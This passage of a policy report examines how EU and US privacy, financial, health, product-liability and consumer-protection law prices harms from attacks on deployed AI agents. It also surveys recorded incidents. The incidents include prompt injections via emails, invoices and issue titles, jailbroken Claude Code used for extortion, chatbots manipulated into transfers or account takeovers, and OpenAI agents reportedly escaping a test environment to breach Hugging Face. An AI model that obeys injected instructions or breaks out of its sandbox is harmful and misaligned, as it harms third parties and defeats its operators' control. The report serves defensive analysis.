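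The Commission had proposed letting the duties start six or twelve months after it confirmed that the standards and other tools were ready. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the Spanish law firm Cuatrecasas, explains that Parliament and the Council rejected this in favour of fixed dates. The duties will start on those dates even if the standards are delayed again. Without a cybersecurity standard, providers would have to decide for themselves what "appropriate" protection means.

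A standard wouldn't settle what deployers must do, since Article 15 applies to providers. The amendments add deployers' duties to the topics on which the Commission must issue guidelines. Those guidelines could clarify some of these duties, for example by explaining when monitoring a high-risk system includes watching for prompt injections.

Many older systems will be exempt from the high-risk duties. If a provider lawfully puts a system on the market before the relevant date, the duties apply only if its design later changes significantly. Providers can also sell further copies of the same model without meeting the new requirements. The exemption also covers deployers, but those using systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The exemption could discourage providers from redesigning old systems to make them safer, because a redesign might trigger all the other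 requirements. Small security fixes probably wouldn't count as a significant change.

### Enforcement so far

Regulators have started with model developers. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate developers' models, restrict access to them and impose fines. Stan's earlier article, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026), reports that the evaluation unit has 36 staff, fewer than many of the companies it oversees could assign to a single product.

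On 24 August the Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to developers of general-purpose models, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In October, Euronews described incidents at AI companies as the first test of the rules (*EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). By late November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, 2026).

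None of these steps concerned a company that had only built a product on someone else's model. National authorities supervise most such companies. The AI Office normally supervises a deployer only if it is also the system's provider or belongs to the provider's corporate group. The provider must usually also have developed the underlying model, unless the system is part of a very large online platform or search engine. A national authority would therefore supervise Pellow.

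Most deployers therefore have little reason at present to fear a fine under the Act over an attack. Some may already be preparing for 2027, and large customers may demand compliance before the law requires it. But if a company prioritizes leaks over hijacked agents in 2026, fines under the AI Act can't explain that choice, because they apply to neither.

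## What sector rules, privacy law and civil liability add

A deployer that makes preventing data leaks its first priority in 2026 is probably thinking of privacy law. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018 to almost every company that handles personal data in the EU, whether or not it uses AI. When Pellow's assistant reveals a customer's address, Pellow's lawyer can look up the duty, the reporting deadline and the maximum fine, but has nothing similar to consult about the letters to pensioners.

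### Why a leak has a price

Article 32 of the GDPR requires security "appropriate to the risk", taking into account the state of the art, the cost of the measures and the danger to the people whose data a company holds. This applies to the *controller*, which decides why and how to use the data, and any *processor* that handles the data for it. Pellow is the controller of its customers' records, and its model supplier is usually a processor, so both can be at fault for the same leak.

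The GDPR also counts the unauthorised destruction or alteration of records as a breach, so an agent that wipes customer accounts on an attacker's instructions causes one. The company must report a breach to the privacy authority within 72 hours of learning about it, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. If the risk to people is high, the company must tell them as well. Fines for poor security can reach €10m or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The limit rises to €20m or 4% if the authority finds a violation of the GDPR's basic principles, which include keeping data secure.

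Victims can also claim compensation. In December 2023, in a case about a hack of Bulgaria's tax agency, the EU's Court of Justice held that a successful hack doesn't prove that security was inadequate, but that the agency had to prove its security was appropriate. The court also held that fear that criminals will misuse the data can count as damage. A deployer is therefore in a similar position to the American banks that had to justify disputed withdrawals, but unlike them it can avoid paying by showing that its measures were appropriate. This gives it a reason to collect evidence of its precautions as well as to take them.

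What counts as appropriate for a language model is unsettled. Ludvigsen (2025), in *Large Language Models as a (Bad) Security Norm*, argues that the models' inherent weaknesses conflict with good security practice and with EU security duties. Ludvigsen proposes surrounding the model with other systems, doing more than the law requires, or not using a model for some jobs. The paper is mainly about companies that build security systems with AI, and its evidence that models write poor code comes from studies of tools now years out of date. Its point about manipulation is less dated. A privacy authority could reasonably tell Pellow that filtering the assistant's answers was never appropriate when Pellow could have limited which records the assistant could open.

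American law makes the cost of some leaks even easier to estimate. California lets customers claim between $107 and $799 each, without proving any loss, when poor security exposes certain unencrypted data. For a leak affecting 50,000 Californians, that comes to between $5.35m and about $40m. The law covers details such as social security numbers, medical information and bank account numbers with their passwords, but not a home address with an order history, which may be the most dangerous information a shop holds about a customer in hiding.

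A lawyer can estimate the cost of a leak because the law specifies what the company must protect and requires it to tell the victims, and the records can be counted. Pellow does not send a similar notice to the pensioner who was swindled.

The EU may soon narrow the reporting duty. Under a proposal described in Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus Package*, companies would have to report a breach to the authority only if it was likely to put people at high risk, and they would have longer to do it. They would also use a single portal for reports that several laws now require separately (European Parliament, *Simplification of the digital legislative framework*). Member states agreed their position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026), but they still have to negotiate with Parliament (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). A higher threshold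 would tie reporting more closely to harm, because companies would no longer report most leaks of a single address but should still report one that exposed a customer in hiding, though it would also rely on companies to judge the danger of their own leaks.

### Banks and the agents that move their money

In finance, general technology rules cover the office agent that the AI Act does not regulate. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to 20 types of financial company since January 2025. These companies must manage the risks of all their information systems, test those systems and supervise their technology suppliers, and they stay responsible for work they outsource. The AFM, the Dutch financial markets regulator, says companies must also record every technology incident and report the major ones.

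The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1772* (2024) defines a major incident as one that affects critical services and either involves malicious access that could lead to data losses or passes two other thresholds. One of these is passed when the incident affects more than 10% of the clients using a service, or more than 100,000 of them, and another when it receives any media coverage.

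Several of these criteria measure damage to the bank and its clients, and give little weight to harm to outsiders. The number of affected clients includes third parties only if a client's contract names them as beneficiaries. Economic impact means the bank's own costs, including stolen funds it is liable for, compensation and legal advice. If a hijacked agent tricks strangers out of €1m and the bank owes them nothing, their loss does not count towards economic impact.

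The rule on malicious access may cover the attack anyway. The regulation's introduction classes unauthorised access to critical systems as always major, because it may spread to other companies. An attacker who hides an instruction in an invoice never logs in, so it's less clear whether they have "accessed" the bank's systems. A regulator could answer that controlling an agent with access is equivalent. DORA also has a useful rule for small, repeated thefts. Incidents with the same apparent cause count as one if they happen at least twice in six months and are major when added together.

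In April 2026 the three US federal banking agencies replaced their guidance on *model risk*, the danger that a bank relies on a faulty calculation. *Model Risk Management* (2026), from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, excludes generative and agentic AI because they are new and changing quickly. It also states that supervisors won't criticize a bank solely for ignoring the guidance.

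Banks' AI agents are still supervised. Sullivan & Cromwell, a law firm, points out that the excluded tools still fall under the general expectations for risk management, and KPMG's *Model Risk Management Revised Interagency Guidance* (2026) notes that supervisors can still object when weak risk management is linked to unsafe practices or violations of law. But the April document doesn't help a bank's engineers work out how to secure an agent.

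In November, the OCC (2026) issued a framework for its examiners. The document calls AI "super intelligence", following a presidential order, but means ordinary AI systems. It ranks AI uses by the consequences of failure or misuse, how much authority the bank has handed over and how closely people supervise, rather than by how sophisticated the technology is. In its example, a simple agent that can start transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) adds that examiners may treat an agent's permissions and tools as part of its attack surface, meaning the ways an attacker could get at the bank.

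This framework is much closer to a harm-driven ranking than anything the AI Act requires for an office agent. If the accountancy firm were a bank, the framework would rank its email agent above its applicant-scoring system. However, it creates no enforceable requirements, and the factors it lists include customer and financial impact but not losses to strangers. Banks may follow it anyway, because their inspectors read it.

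Pape (2026), in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*, reported that state attorneys general had asked Congress for firmer rules, the opposite of the agencies' approach. State authorities supervise about 79% of American banks, and their umbrella group has published its own questions and risk tiers for examiners (Pape (2026), in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*). Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes (2026), in *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say*, reported that federal regulators were already asking banks whether they could control increasingly autonomous systems. In Europe, supervisors were pressing banks to improve their recovery plans. Those accounts come from unnamed sources, but they suggest that supervisors question deployers well before any formal rule applies.

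New York's 2017 cybersecurity regulation, Part 500, covers the banks, insurers and other companies that the state's Department of Financial Services licenses. Each year, a company's chief executive and its head of security must both sign a statement on whether it complied. In October 2024 the department sent companies a letter explaining how the regulation applies to AI. The letter covered the risks of a company's own AI systems as well as attackers' use of AI (Byte Back's *NYDFS Issues Guidance to Mitigate AI Cybersecurity Risks* (2024)). Mayer Brown (2024) stressed that the letter added no new rules.

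Two more letters followed in May 2026. One concerns the most advanced models, which may help attackers find and exploit weaknesses faster, according to Sidley's *New York Department of Financial Services Issues Coordinated Guidance*. These letters add no legal requirements either, though the department expects companies to take concrete steps (Willkie's *NYDFS Issues Two Industry Letters Addressing Heightened Cybersecurity Risks* (2026)). A security team that takes its priorities from the advisory on advanced models will work on patching software before criminals with better tools can exploit it. That is sensible, but limiting what the bank's own agent can do is a separate task.

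An American bank's strongest incentive may still be its duty to refund most unauthorised electronic transfers from consumer accounts, including those a hijacked agent makes. EU banks have a similar duty. But if a criminal uses the bank's chatbot to persuade customers to make the transfer themselves, American federal rules usually don't require a refund.

### Hospitals, records and devices

The main American security rule for health care, the Security Rule under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), protects records. It applies to health care providers that bill electronically, health insurers and the contractors that handle patient data for them. Clark Hill's *HIPAA Security Rule Update Delayed Until 2027* summarises the standard as reasonable and appropriate administrative, physical and technical safeguards. A hospital shows that it took care mainly through a written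 analysis of the risks to its electronic records and evidence that it acted on the analysis.

The government proposed more specific HIPAA security requirements in late 2024 and received nearly 5,000 comments, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Feds push back HIPAA security rule overhaul to July 2027*. The final version was due in May 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *HHS Updates HIPAA Rulemaking Timeframes* (2026) notes that the health department has since moved it to July 2027 and reclassified it as a long-term action. Hospitals are therefore deploying AI agents under a rule from 2003. The rule's flexibility helps, since "reasonable and appropriate" can include limits on an agent that nobody imagined back then.

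If patient data gets out, HIPAA requires the hospital to presume a breach unless it can show a low probability that the data was compromised. The hospital has up to 60 days to tell the patients. If at least 500 people are affected, it must also tell the federal health department by the same deadline, and the department publishes the incident. Patients can't sue under HIPAA, but they can sue under state law, and the notification letter makes that much easier.

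The breach notification rule doesn't fit some more dangerous attacks well. Suppose a hidden instruction makes a hospital's agent delete a penicillin allergy from a patient's chart. The Security Rule covers this, because hospitals must protect the accuracy of records as well as their confidentiality. But the breach notification rule applies when someone improperly obtains, sees, uses or discloses data, and the attacker may never have seen the chart. The hospital might not have to notify the patient about the deleted allergy, even though a leaked appointment reminder could clearly require a letter. If the patient dies and someone works out why the allergy was missing, a malpractice claim could cost the hospital far more than the leak.

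Medical device rules address physical harm more directly, but they mostly bind manufacturers. Since 2023, companies seeking US approval for a connected device have had to show that it is secure, list its software components and plan how to fix weaknesses found later. EU law also requires device makers to protect their software against unauthorised access. The hospital's duty begins once something goes wrong. In the United States, it must notify the manufacturer and the Food and Drug Administration within ten working days if a device may have caused a death. An agent that schedules appointments or drafts letters usually isn't a medical device, so these rules usually don't apply to it, even if it can edit patients' charts.

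### Product liability in the EU

The revised Product Liability Directive reverses this emphasis by compensating people for injuries rather than leaks. It applies, through each member state's national law, to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. Software counts as a product, including AI systems and cloud software.

Liability falls mainly on the *manufacturer*, which can be a company that develops a product, sells someone else's under its own name, or builds one for its own use. If Pellow builds an assistant around a bought model, it is probably the assistant's manufacturer, with the model's developer as the manufacturer of a component. If the component was defective, each can be liable for the whole loss. A company that only uses a finished product normally isn't liable under the directive, but one that substantially modifies the product can be. A deployer's exposure therefore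 depends heavily on how much of the system it built, much as it does under the AI Act.

The directive covers three kinds of loss:

- death and injury, including medically recognised psychological harm
- damage to property, except the defective product itself and property used only for work
- destruction or corruption of data that the victim doesn't use professionally

Only individuals can claim compensation, and the directive's introduction excludes purely financial losses, privacy violations and discrimination unless they accompany a loss on the list. A claim could arise if an attacker manipulates a health chatbot into recommending a fatal dose, or if an assistant deletes a family's photographs. Stolen savings probably wouldn't support a claim, because nothing was physically damaged, and neither would a leaked address. None of the five attacks on Pellow's assistant fits the list well.

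Where the directive does apply, a manufacturer is liable even if it was careful, unless it can prove a defence, such as that the state of scientific knowledge didn't allow anyone to discover the defect. Courts deciding whether a product was defective must consider cybersecurity requirements that affect safety. A manufacturer can also be liable for failing to supply a security update that was within its control. It can't exclude liability in its terms of service, or reduce what it owes an injured person because a criminal exploited a weakness in the product.

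Victims also get help proving their claims. A court can order a company to disclose what it knows about the product, and can presume a defect if the company refuses. The court must also presume a defect if the product violated a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of damage the victim suffered. Once the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems start, a provider that neglected its security could therefore be penalized by a regulator and also lose a lawsuit brought by an injured user.

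For injuries, this comes close to Shavell's ideal, in which a company pays for the harm whether or not anyone can observe its precautions. National law still governs financial losses, and victims generally have to prove fault. The European Commission proposed a separate directive to make fault-based claims over AI easier, but withdrew it in 2025.

### Negligence and consumer protection in the United States

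An American victim who sues for negligence must show that the company owed a duty of care, failed to meet it and thereby caused a loss. People who suffered physical injury or had a contract with the company have the best chance. Many states restrict negligence claims by strangers who lost only money, and courts are often reluctant to hold a company liable for a crime committed by someone else. Both problems apply to the pensioner, a stranger to the company who lost only money, and lost it to a criminal. A plaintiff could argue that the company supplied the agent the criminal used and left it unguarded, but the outcome would vary by state.

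Lawsuits are increasing nonetheless. The American Banker opinion piece *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* cites a report by MIT and the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re that found 978% growth in generative AI lawsuits between 2021 and 2025. The starting year predates ChatGPT, so the percentage mostly reflects how few cases there were then. The report also warns of large gaps in standard insurance coverage, which would make deployers pay more of the cost themselves.

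Consumer protection law gives more weight to outsiders' losses. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a practice as unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. The injured people need not be the company's customers. In 2010 a federal appeals court upheld the FTC's case against Neovi, which ran a website for creating and sending cheques. Neovi hadn't properly verified that users controlled the bank accounts they named, and fraudsters had used the site to take money from strangers. The court rejected the argument that only the fraudsters were to blame.

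That case should worry any deployer whose agent can send payment requests to anyone. The threat has weakened since 2021, when the Supreme Court took away the power the FTC had used to recover money in such cases. For a first offence of this kind, the FTC can usually get an order to change the practice but no fine. State law can be harsher. California's unfair competition law allows civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, and up to $2,500 more when the victim is elderly or disabled. If a court held a deployer responsible for frauds on 500 pensioners and treated each as a violation, the penalty could reach $2.5m. The crime Pellow's lawyer ranked last could therefore bring the deployer a substantial penalty, though no lawyer can say how likely a court is to impose it.

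The 2026 investigations have targeted developers. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped their test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Dempsey reports in *AI security incidents accelerate global regulatory response* that fifteen state attorneys general told OpenAI on 3 August to preserve its records, saying that it might have violated consumer protection and data privacy laws. Alabama issued a subpoena on 20 August, and California issued one on 30 September as part of a wider investigation.

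The FTC also opened a consumer protection investigation, and CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) that the agency had demanded documents from both companies. None of these demands went to a business that had built a product on someone else's model, and the Hugging Face break-in involved no jailbreak by a customer. For deployers, these events mainly show that officials are willing to apply general consumer law, which also covers shops, to the behaviour of AI agents.

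Congress may shift more of the cost to developers. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), in the newsletter Transformer, describes a draft SAFE AI Act that would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. The bill is still a discussion draft with one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start. Victims of a hijacked agent could sue one wealthy developer more easily than they could find thousands of small deployers. But the deployer decides whether an agent can move money. If the developer paid for every unintended transfer, the deployer would have less reason to set a limit on transfers, unless the developer required one in its contract or charged more to customers without one.

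### The same hijacked agent in three organisations

In a hypothetical case, a state-chartered bank, a non-profit hospital and a furniture shop, all in New York, use the same office agent, which reads invoices, opens records, makes payments and sends emails. A hidden instruction in an invoice takes control of the agent overnight. The agent sends a thief files on 2,000 people, pays out $200,000, corrupts some records, and emails 500 strangers who then pay the thief $1m.

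| What the agent does | Bank | Hospital | Shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaks files on 2,000 people | Tells its regulator within 72 hours and writes to customers | Tells the state within 72 hours, and writes to patients and the federal health department within 60 days | May owe nobody a notice if the files hold only names, addresses and orders |
| Pays out $200,000 | Refunds consumers if the money came from their accounts | Loses its own money | Loses its own money |
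| Corrupts records | Must investigate and correct errors that customers report | Risks a malpractice claim if a patient is hurt | Sends some sofas to the wrong address |
| Tricks 500 strangers out of $1m | Uncertain claims for negligence, and banking regulators can treat it as unfair | Uncertain claims for negligence, and little to fear from the FTC | Uncertain claims for negligence, and the FTC can treat it as unfair |

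Sector rules make the largest difference to the leak. The bank and the hospital must investigate quickly and tell people, and supervisors may then ask about everything else the agent did. New York law generally requires the shop to protect certain private information, but order history isn't included. The gap would be smaller in the EU because the GDPR would cover all three leaks, though DORA would still give the bank many more duties than the shop.

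The hospital and the shop need less legal pressure to protect payments, since they already want to keep their own money. Only the bank has a special duty to repay other people, and its examiners also ask about AI, so it would probably have limited the agent's payments before the attack. The hospital's lawyer would have worried more about which patient files the agent could open, and limiting that access would also have reduced the danger of corrupted charts.

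The people who lose the most have the weakest legal claims. The FTC has no authority over banks, whose own regulators enforce the same standard, and rarely has authority over non-profit organisations, so only the least regulated of the three organisations has to be concerned about FTC action. State officials could try to pursue any of them. A simple restriction, such as requiring a person to approve emails that ask new recipients for money, could have prevented the strangers' $1m loss, but no rule specifically requires any of the three to have such a restriction. The OCC's framework would at least prompt an examiner to ask what the agent is allowed to do, but the OCC doesn't supervise state-chartered banks.

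## Harm and legal cost in recorded incidents

Air Canada had to pay C$812.02 because the chatbot on its website gave a bereaved customer the wrong advice about a fare. Nobody had attacked the chatbot. Criminals have since used AI systems to extort health care providers, steal cryptocurrency and take over other people's accounts, mostly without any publicly known fine, ruling or settlement against the company that supplied or ran the system.

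### A bereavement fare and a one-dollar car

Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about bereavement fares in November 2022, on the day Moffatt's grandmother died. The chatbot said passengers could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of buying a ticket, even after travelling. Air Canada's policy didn't allow claims after travel, and the airline refused the refund. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claims decision, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal awarded Moffatt C$650.88 for the overpaid fares. Interest and fees brought the total to about 125% of that loss.

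Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot said. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers called this "a remarkable submission" and held the airline responsible for everything on its website. The conversation took place 19 days before the release of ChatGPT, and Air Canada never explained how its chatbot worked, so the chatbot may not have used a language model. Another page of the site stated the policy correctly, and checking the chatbot's answers against that page would probably have prevented the dispute.

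In December 2023 Chris Bakke, a software engineer, got the chatbot of a Chevrolet dealer in Watsonville, California, to agree to sell a new Tahoe for $1 and to call this "a legally binding offer". Upworthy's *Software engineer tricks a car dealership chatbot* puts the car's price at over $76,000. According to an article in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about AI failures, the dealer didn't honour the deal, and it shut the chatbot down once crowds began visiting the site.

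Moffatt's case depended on the customer having reasonably relied on the chatbot. Bakke would have struggled to win a similar case because he had told the chatbot what to say. The dealer had bought the chatbot from Fullpath, which sells software to car dealers, and either company could have stopped it from agreeing to prices. Market Realist reports that Fullpath's chief executive had received an alert about unusually high traffic on the site, which a single thief working quietly would not have set off.

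The OECD's *BMW Toronto AI Chatbot Offers Incorrect Buy-Back Price, Causing Customer Harm* (2026) describes how a Toronto BMW dealership's chatbot offered a customer too much for his car. The dealership withdrew the offer, but after press coverage it feared bad publicity and honoured the offer without the case going to a tribunal.

### Demonstrated leaks and a real theft

In June 2025 Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, a weakness in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a company's emails and documents. Hidden instructions in an email could make Copilot send internal data to an outsider without the employee clicking on anything. Microsoft rated the weakness 9.3 out of 10 for severity, fixed it on its own servers and said no customers had been affected. Three months later Noma Security showed that hidden instructions could extract customer records from Agentforce, Salesforce's platform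 for building AI agents, and Salesforce fixed that weakness as well.

Both were demonstrations with no known victims, so nobody had a loss to claim. A company using Copilot could have limited which files the assistant could open, but it couldn't have fixed the product itself.

In August 2025, thieves used stolen access credentials belonging to Drift, a sales chat assistant owned by the software company Salesloft, to copy records from the Salesforce databases of more than 700 organisations. Several of these organisations had to warn their customers. The thieves didn't need to trick a language model, because the credentials already gave access to the databases, so filtering the assistant's output would have made no difference. Narrower permissions would have reduced the loss, as would restrictions on where the credentials worked.

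### Extortion and espionage with a developer's model

Anthropic's August 2025 threat report describes a criminal who used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, to steal data from at least 17 organisations and threaten to publish it. The targets included health care providers, emergency services and government bodies, and some ransom demands exceeded $500,000. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had jailbroken Claude Code, used it to attack about 30 companies and agencies, and breached a few of them. Outside researchers complained that the company had published too little technical detail for anyone to check its account.

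Another security company, Gambit Security, reported in February 2026 that a hacker had used Claude to take about 150 gigabytes of data from Mexican government agencies. Some of the agencies denied a breach.

The attackers in these cases used Anthropic's product directly, so no deployer could have stopped them by securing its own assistant. Anthropic closed the accounts, and there is no known fine or judgment against it over these intrusions. The victims may well have had higher legal costs than Anthropic, because breach notification duties apply to them regardless of who stole the files.

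The most severe government action against Anthropic over a jailbreak was the June 2026 suspension of two models, which followed a demonstration with no known victims. Export controls are meant to prevent future harm, so they needn't be proportional to past losses. But a developer that ranked jailbreaks by their legal consequences for itself would worry more about that demonstration than about the extortion of 17 organisations.

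### Sexual images made with Grok

In late December 2025, the social network X let its users edit photographs with Grok, a chatbot developed by xAI. Users asked Grok to undress real people, including children, and many of the resulting images spread across X. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) puts the number of child sexual abuse images at 23,000 or more. *Dutch ban Elon Musk’s Grok undressing app over abusive images* (Dutch News, 2026) cites a total of about three million images, a figure from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. The group's figures are estimates extrapolated from a sample.

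Many users didn't need a jailbreak to make sexual deepfakes with Grok. Stanciuc (2026), in *Virginia and Oregon sue Musk's SpaceX over Grok's sexual deepfakes*, reports the two states' allegation that the company promoted a "spicy mode" without proper guardrails. The case therefore concerns missing safeguards more than attackers who defeat good ones. SpaceX now controls both the developer, xAI, and the deployer, X.

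A Dutch court treated both companies as responsible for sexual deepfakes made with Grok, even though users had typed the requests. Offlimits, a Dutch centre against online abuse, sued the companies in February 2026, and they replied that they had added filters. *The Amsterdam District Court issued an immediate ban on Grok-generated sexual deepfakes* (Golunova, 2026) reports that Offlimits produced screenshots showing Grok could still make such images, and that the companies failed to show their measures worked. On 26 March the court banned the images and barred X from offering Grok on its platform while people could still use it to make them.

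That reasoning should interest any deployer that offers someone else's image model, because the court applied it to the platform as well as to the model's developer. But it was a summary ruling in one country, and the ban covers only images of people living in the Netherlands and images made or distributed there (Rechtbank Amsterdam, 2026). The penalty for violating the ban is €100,000 a day, up to €10m. A company that complied from the first day would pay no penalty, even for images it had already produced.

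Jahangir (2026) reports that Offlimits went to court because it thought regulators were moving too slowly. Privacy International's *Collateral Damage* describes investigations by the European Commission and the Irish and British privacy regulators, all under way by May 2026. The privacy regulators asked whether making a sexual image from someone's photograph was unlawful use of personal data, so the law that makes leaks expensive may also apply to these images. Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, began an investigation in January and was still deciding in October whether X had broken the law (The News International, *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content*, 2026). Virginia and Oregon filed the first lawsuits by American states on 23 November, eleven months after the editing feature appeared. The new EU imagery bans took effect only in December.

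Victims have also sued. Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred* reports that a California judge refused to pause a proposed class action or move it to Texas. In Britain, the Labour MP Jess Asato asked the High Court to make xAI build permanent safeguards into Grok (Stanciuc, 2026, *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok*).

SpaceX had set aside $354 million for probable litigation losses by August (MLex's *SpaceX, xAI disclose $354 million in accruals for probable litigation losses* (2026)). This gives only a rough idea of the financial stakes, because the company also faces privacy and patent disputes (Swift's *SpaceX details $350 million in probable litigation losses over AI, privacy, IP* (2026)) and Grok's share is unknown. SpaceX had warned investors in an earlier filing that it could lose access to some markets because of inquiries into sexually abusive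 AI imagery (The Star's *Exclusive-SpaceX warns that inquiries into sexually abusive AI imagery may hurt market* (2026)). For a company of this size, losing a market could matter more than a €10m penalty.

X could have prevented much of the harm by launching the editing feature with working safeguards or not launching it. Vergnolle cites internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team consisted of two or three people for most of 2025. EU law required X to assess the risks of its platform every year, but none of its three reports mentioned Grok, and one classed the spread of child abuse material as a "low risk item". The earlier reports couldn't have covered the editing feature because it didn't exist yet, but Grok was already part of X. This is good evidence that a company can produce the required documents and still miss a grave danger, but it doesn't show that writing them took anyone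 away from safety work.

### Agents hijacked in 2026

Cline makes a programming agent that developers run on their own computers. The company also used a Claude-based agent to sort problem reports, which anyone could post on its public project page. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* records that an unknown person hijacked this sorting agent as one step towards obtaining Cline's publishing credentials. On 17 February 2026, someone used a still-valid credential to release an unauthorised version of Cline's product, which installed another AI agent, OpenClaw, on users' machines.

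There were about 4,000 downloads in eight hours, according to LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026), though each download wasn't necessarily to a separate machine, as the headline implies. Cline said that OpenClaw was harmless and that it had found no evidence of exposed user data. The same route could have delivered software that stole passwords, so the loss was small in large part because of what the attacker chose to install. Cline could have prevented the attack by keeping an agent that read strangers' messages separate from anything that led to its publishing system.

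In May an X user got Grok to authorise a transfer from a cryptocurrency wallet. The wallet belonged to a service called Bankr, which had automatically created it for Grok's X account. BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* puts the loss at roughly $150,000, about 80% of which was recovered. Bankr's founder said that nobody at xAI administered the wallet. Bankr had connected the wallet to a chatbot that strangers could talk to in public. A spending limit or a human approver would have contained the damage whatever Grok's weaknesses.

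The Instagram thefts had more obvious victims. Meta had enabled its AI support assistant to help people recover their accounts. MacRumors' *Meta AI Support Bot Helped Hackers Hijack Instagram Accounts* (2026) reports that the assistant would change the email address on somebody else's account without a verification check, and the attacker could then reset the password. According to Krebs on Security (2026), hackers used pro-Iranian images to briefly deface the dormant Obama White House account and the account of a senior US Space Force official. Malwarebytes' *Meta’s AI support bot happily handed Instagram accounts to hackers* (2026) also lists the beauty retailer Sephora as a victim and dates the abuse back several months.

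Meta issued an emergency fix and said the problem was over. More users then reported losing their accounts, and hackers offered stolen account names for sale (The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta’s AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts*). Meta also develops AI models, but it failed here as a deployer. It could have used ordinary software to require proof of identity before any email address was changed, however persuasive the person in the chat was.

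### Where harm and legal cost diverge

| Case | Kind of case | Victims and loss | Known legal outcome | Could a deployer have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air Canada fare, 2022 | Deployer's error, no attack | One passenger, C$650.88 | Airline had to pay C$812.02 | Yes, by checking answers against its policy |
| One-dollar Chevrolet, 2023 | Demonstration (a prank) on a deployer | No victim | None known | Yes, by barring price agreements |
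| EchoLeak, 2025 | Demonstration on a supplier's product | No known victim | None known | Partly, by limiting the files in reach |
| Drift thefts, 2025 | Attack on a supplier, with victims | Over 700 organisations, cost unknown | Breach notices | Partly, by narrowing permissions |
| Extortion with Claude, 2025 | Attack using a developer's product, with victims | At least 17 organisations, some demands above $500,000 | None known for the developer | No |
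| Grok images, 2025–26 | Misuse involving a developer and a deployer, with victims | Perhaps three million images | Dutch ban, several lawsuits and investigations | Yes, with working safeguards |
| Cline release, 2026 | Attack on a deployer, with victims | About 4,000 downloads, little known damage | None known | Yes, by isolating the agent |
| Grok's wallet, 2026 | Attack on a deployer, with a loss | About $150,000, mostly returned | None known | Yes, with a spending limit |
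| Instagram accounts, 2026 | Attack on a deployer that is also a developer, with victims | Account holders, loss unknown | None known | Yes, with an identity check |

"None known" does not rule out confidential settlements or future lawsuits. Moffatt waited 15 months for an order worth a few hundred dollars, so it is too early to conclude that the 2026 hijackings will cost nothing.

On present evidence, the gap between harm and legal cost is widest for extortion, where victims lost the most and the developer has no known legal costs. It is also wide for the hijacked agents, the attacks that deployers were best placed to prevent. Measures as simple as a spending limit were available, and no one is known to have faced a legal penalty for omitting them. Cline, Meta and the Chevrolet dealer all acted without a court order once an attack became public. Commercial pressure evidently works quickly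 after an embarrassment, but in these cases it hadn't prompted enough action beforehand to prevent the attack.

The Grok images are the main counterexample, because the harm was grave and officials in many countries responded. The victims could see what had happened to them and knew which product had made the images, and much of the material was already illegal. An extorted hospital, by contrast, may never learn which model its attacker used. This fits the argument that liability weakens when victims can't trace the cause, although a developer as well known as Grok's would attract lawsuits in any case.

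The recorded incidents show that a company choosing its defences by legal exposure would have little reason to start with its agents' permissions, though not that companies actually choose this way.

### Why the record can't give rates

Nine well-known cases are a poor sample for estimating how often hijackings happen. Calculating that rate requires the number of hijackings and either the number of agents running or the number of attempted attacks. Two large databases, the AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor, lack these totals because they collect cases that others have already made public.

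Legal duties affect which incidents become public. Suppose companies suffer 100 leaks and 100 agent hijackings in a year. Because the law requires notices for many leaks, 60 become public, while only five hijackings do. Anyone counting public cases would conclude that leaks were twelve times as common, though both were equally common. A deployer that used this count to set its priorities would give leaks more weight because of disclosure law, while believing that the evidence justified it.

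The same problem affects records of lawsuits. US securities law required SpaceX to disclose its legal risks to investors, and the filing got its own entry in the OECD's monitor, *SpaceX Faces Legal and Reputational Fallout Over Grok AI's Explicit Content* (2026). A private company facing the same complaints would not have had to publish such a filing. The entry's summary, which the monitor labels as AI-generated, links over $500 million in reserves to the Grok images. MLex and Swift describe a smaller sum in August that also covered other disputes, so the summary is a weak basis for estimating what the images cost.

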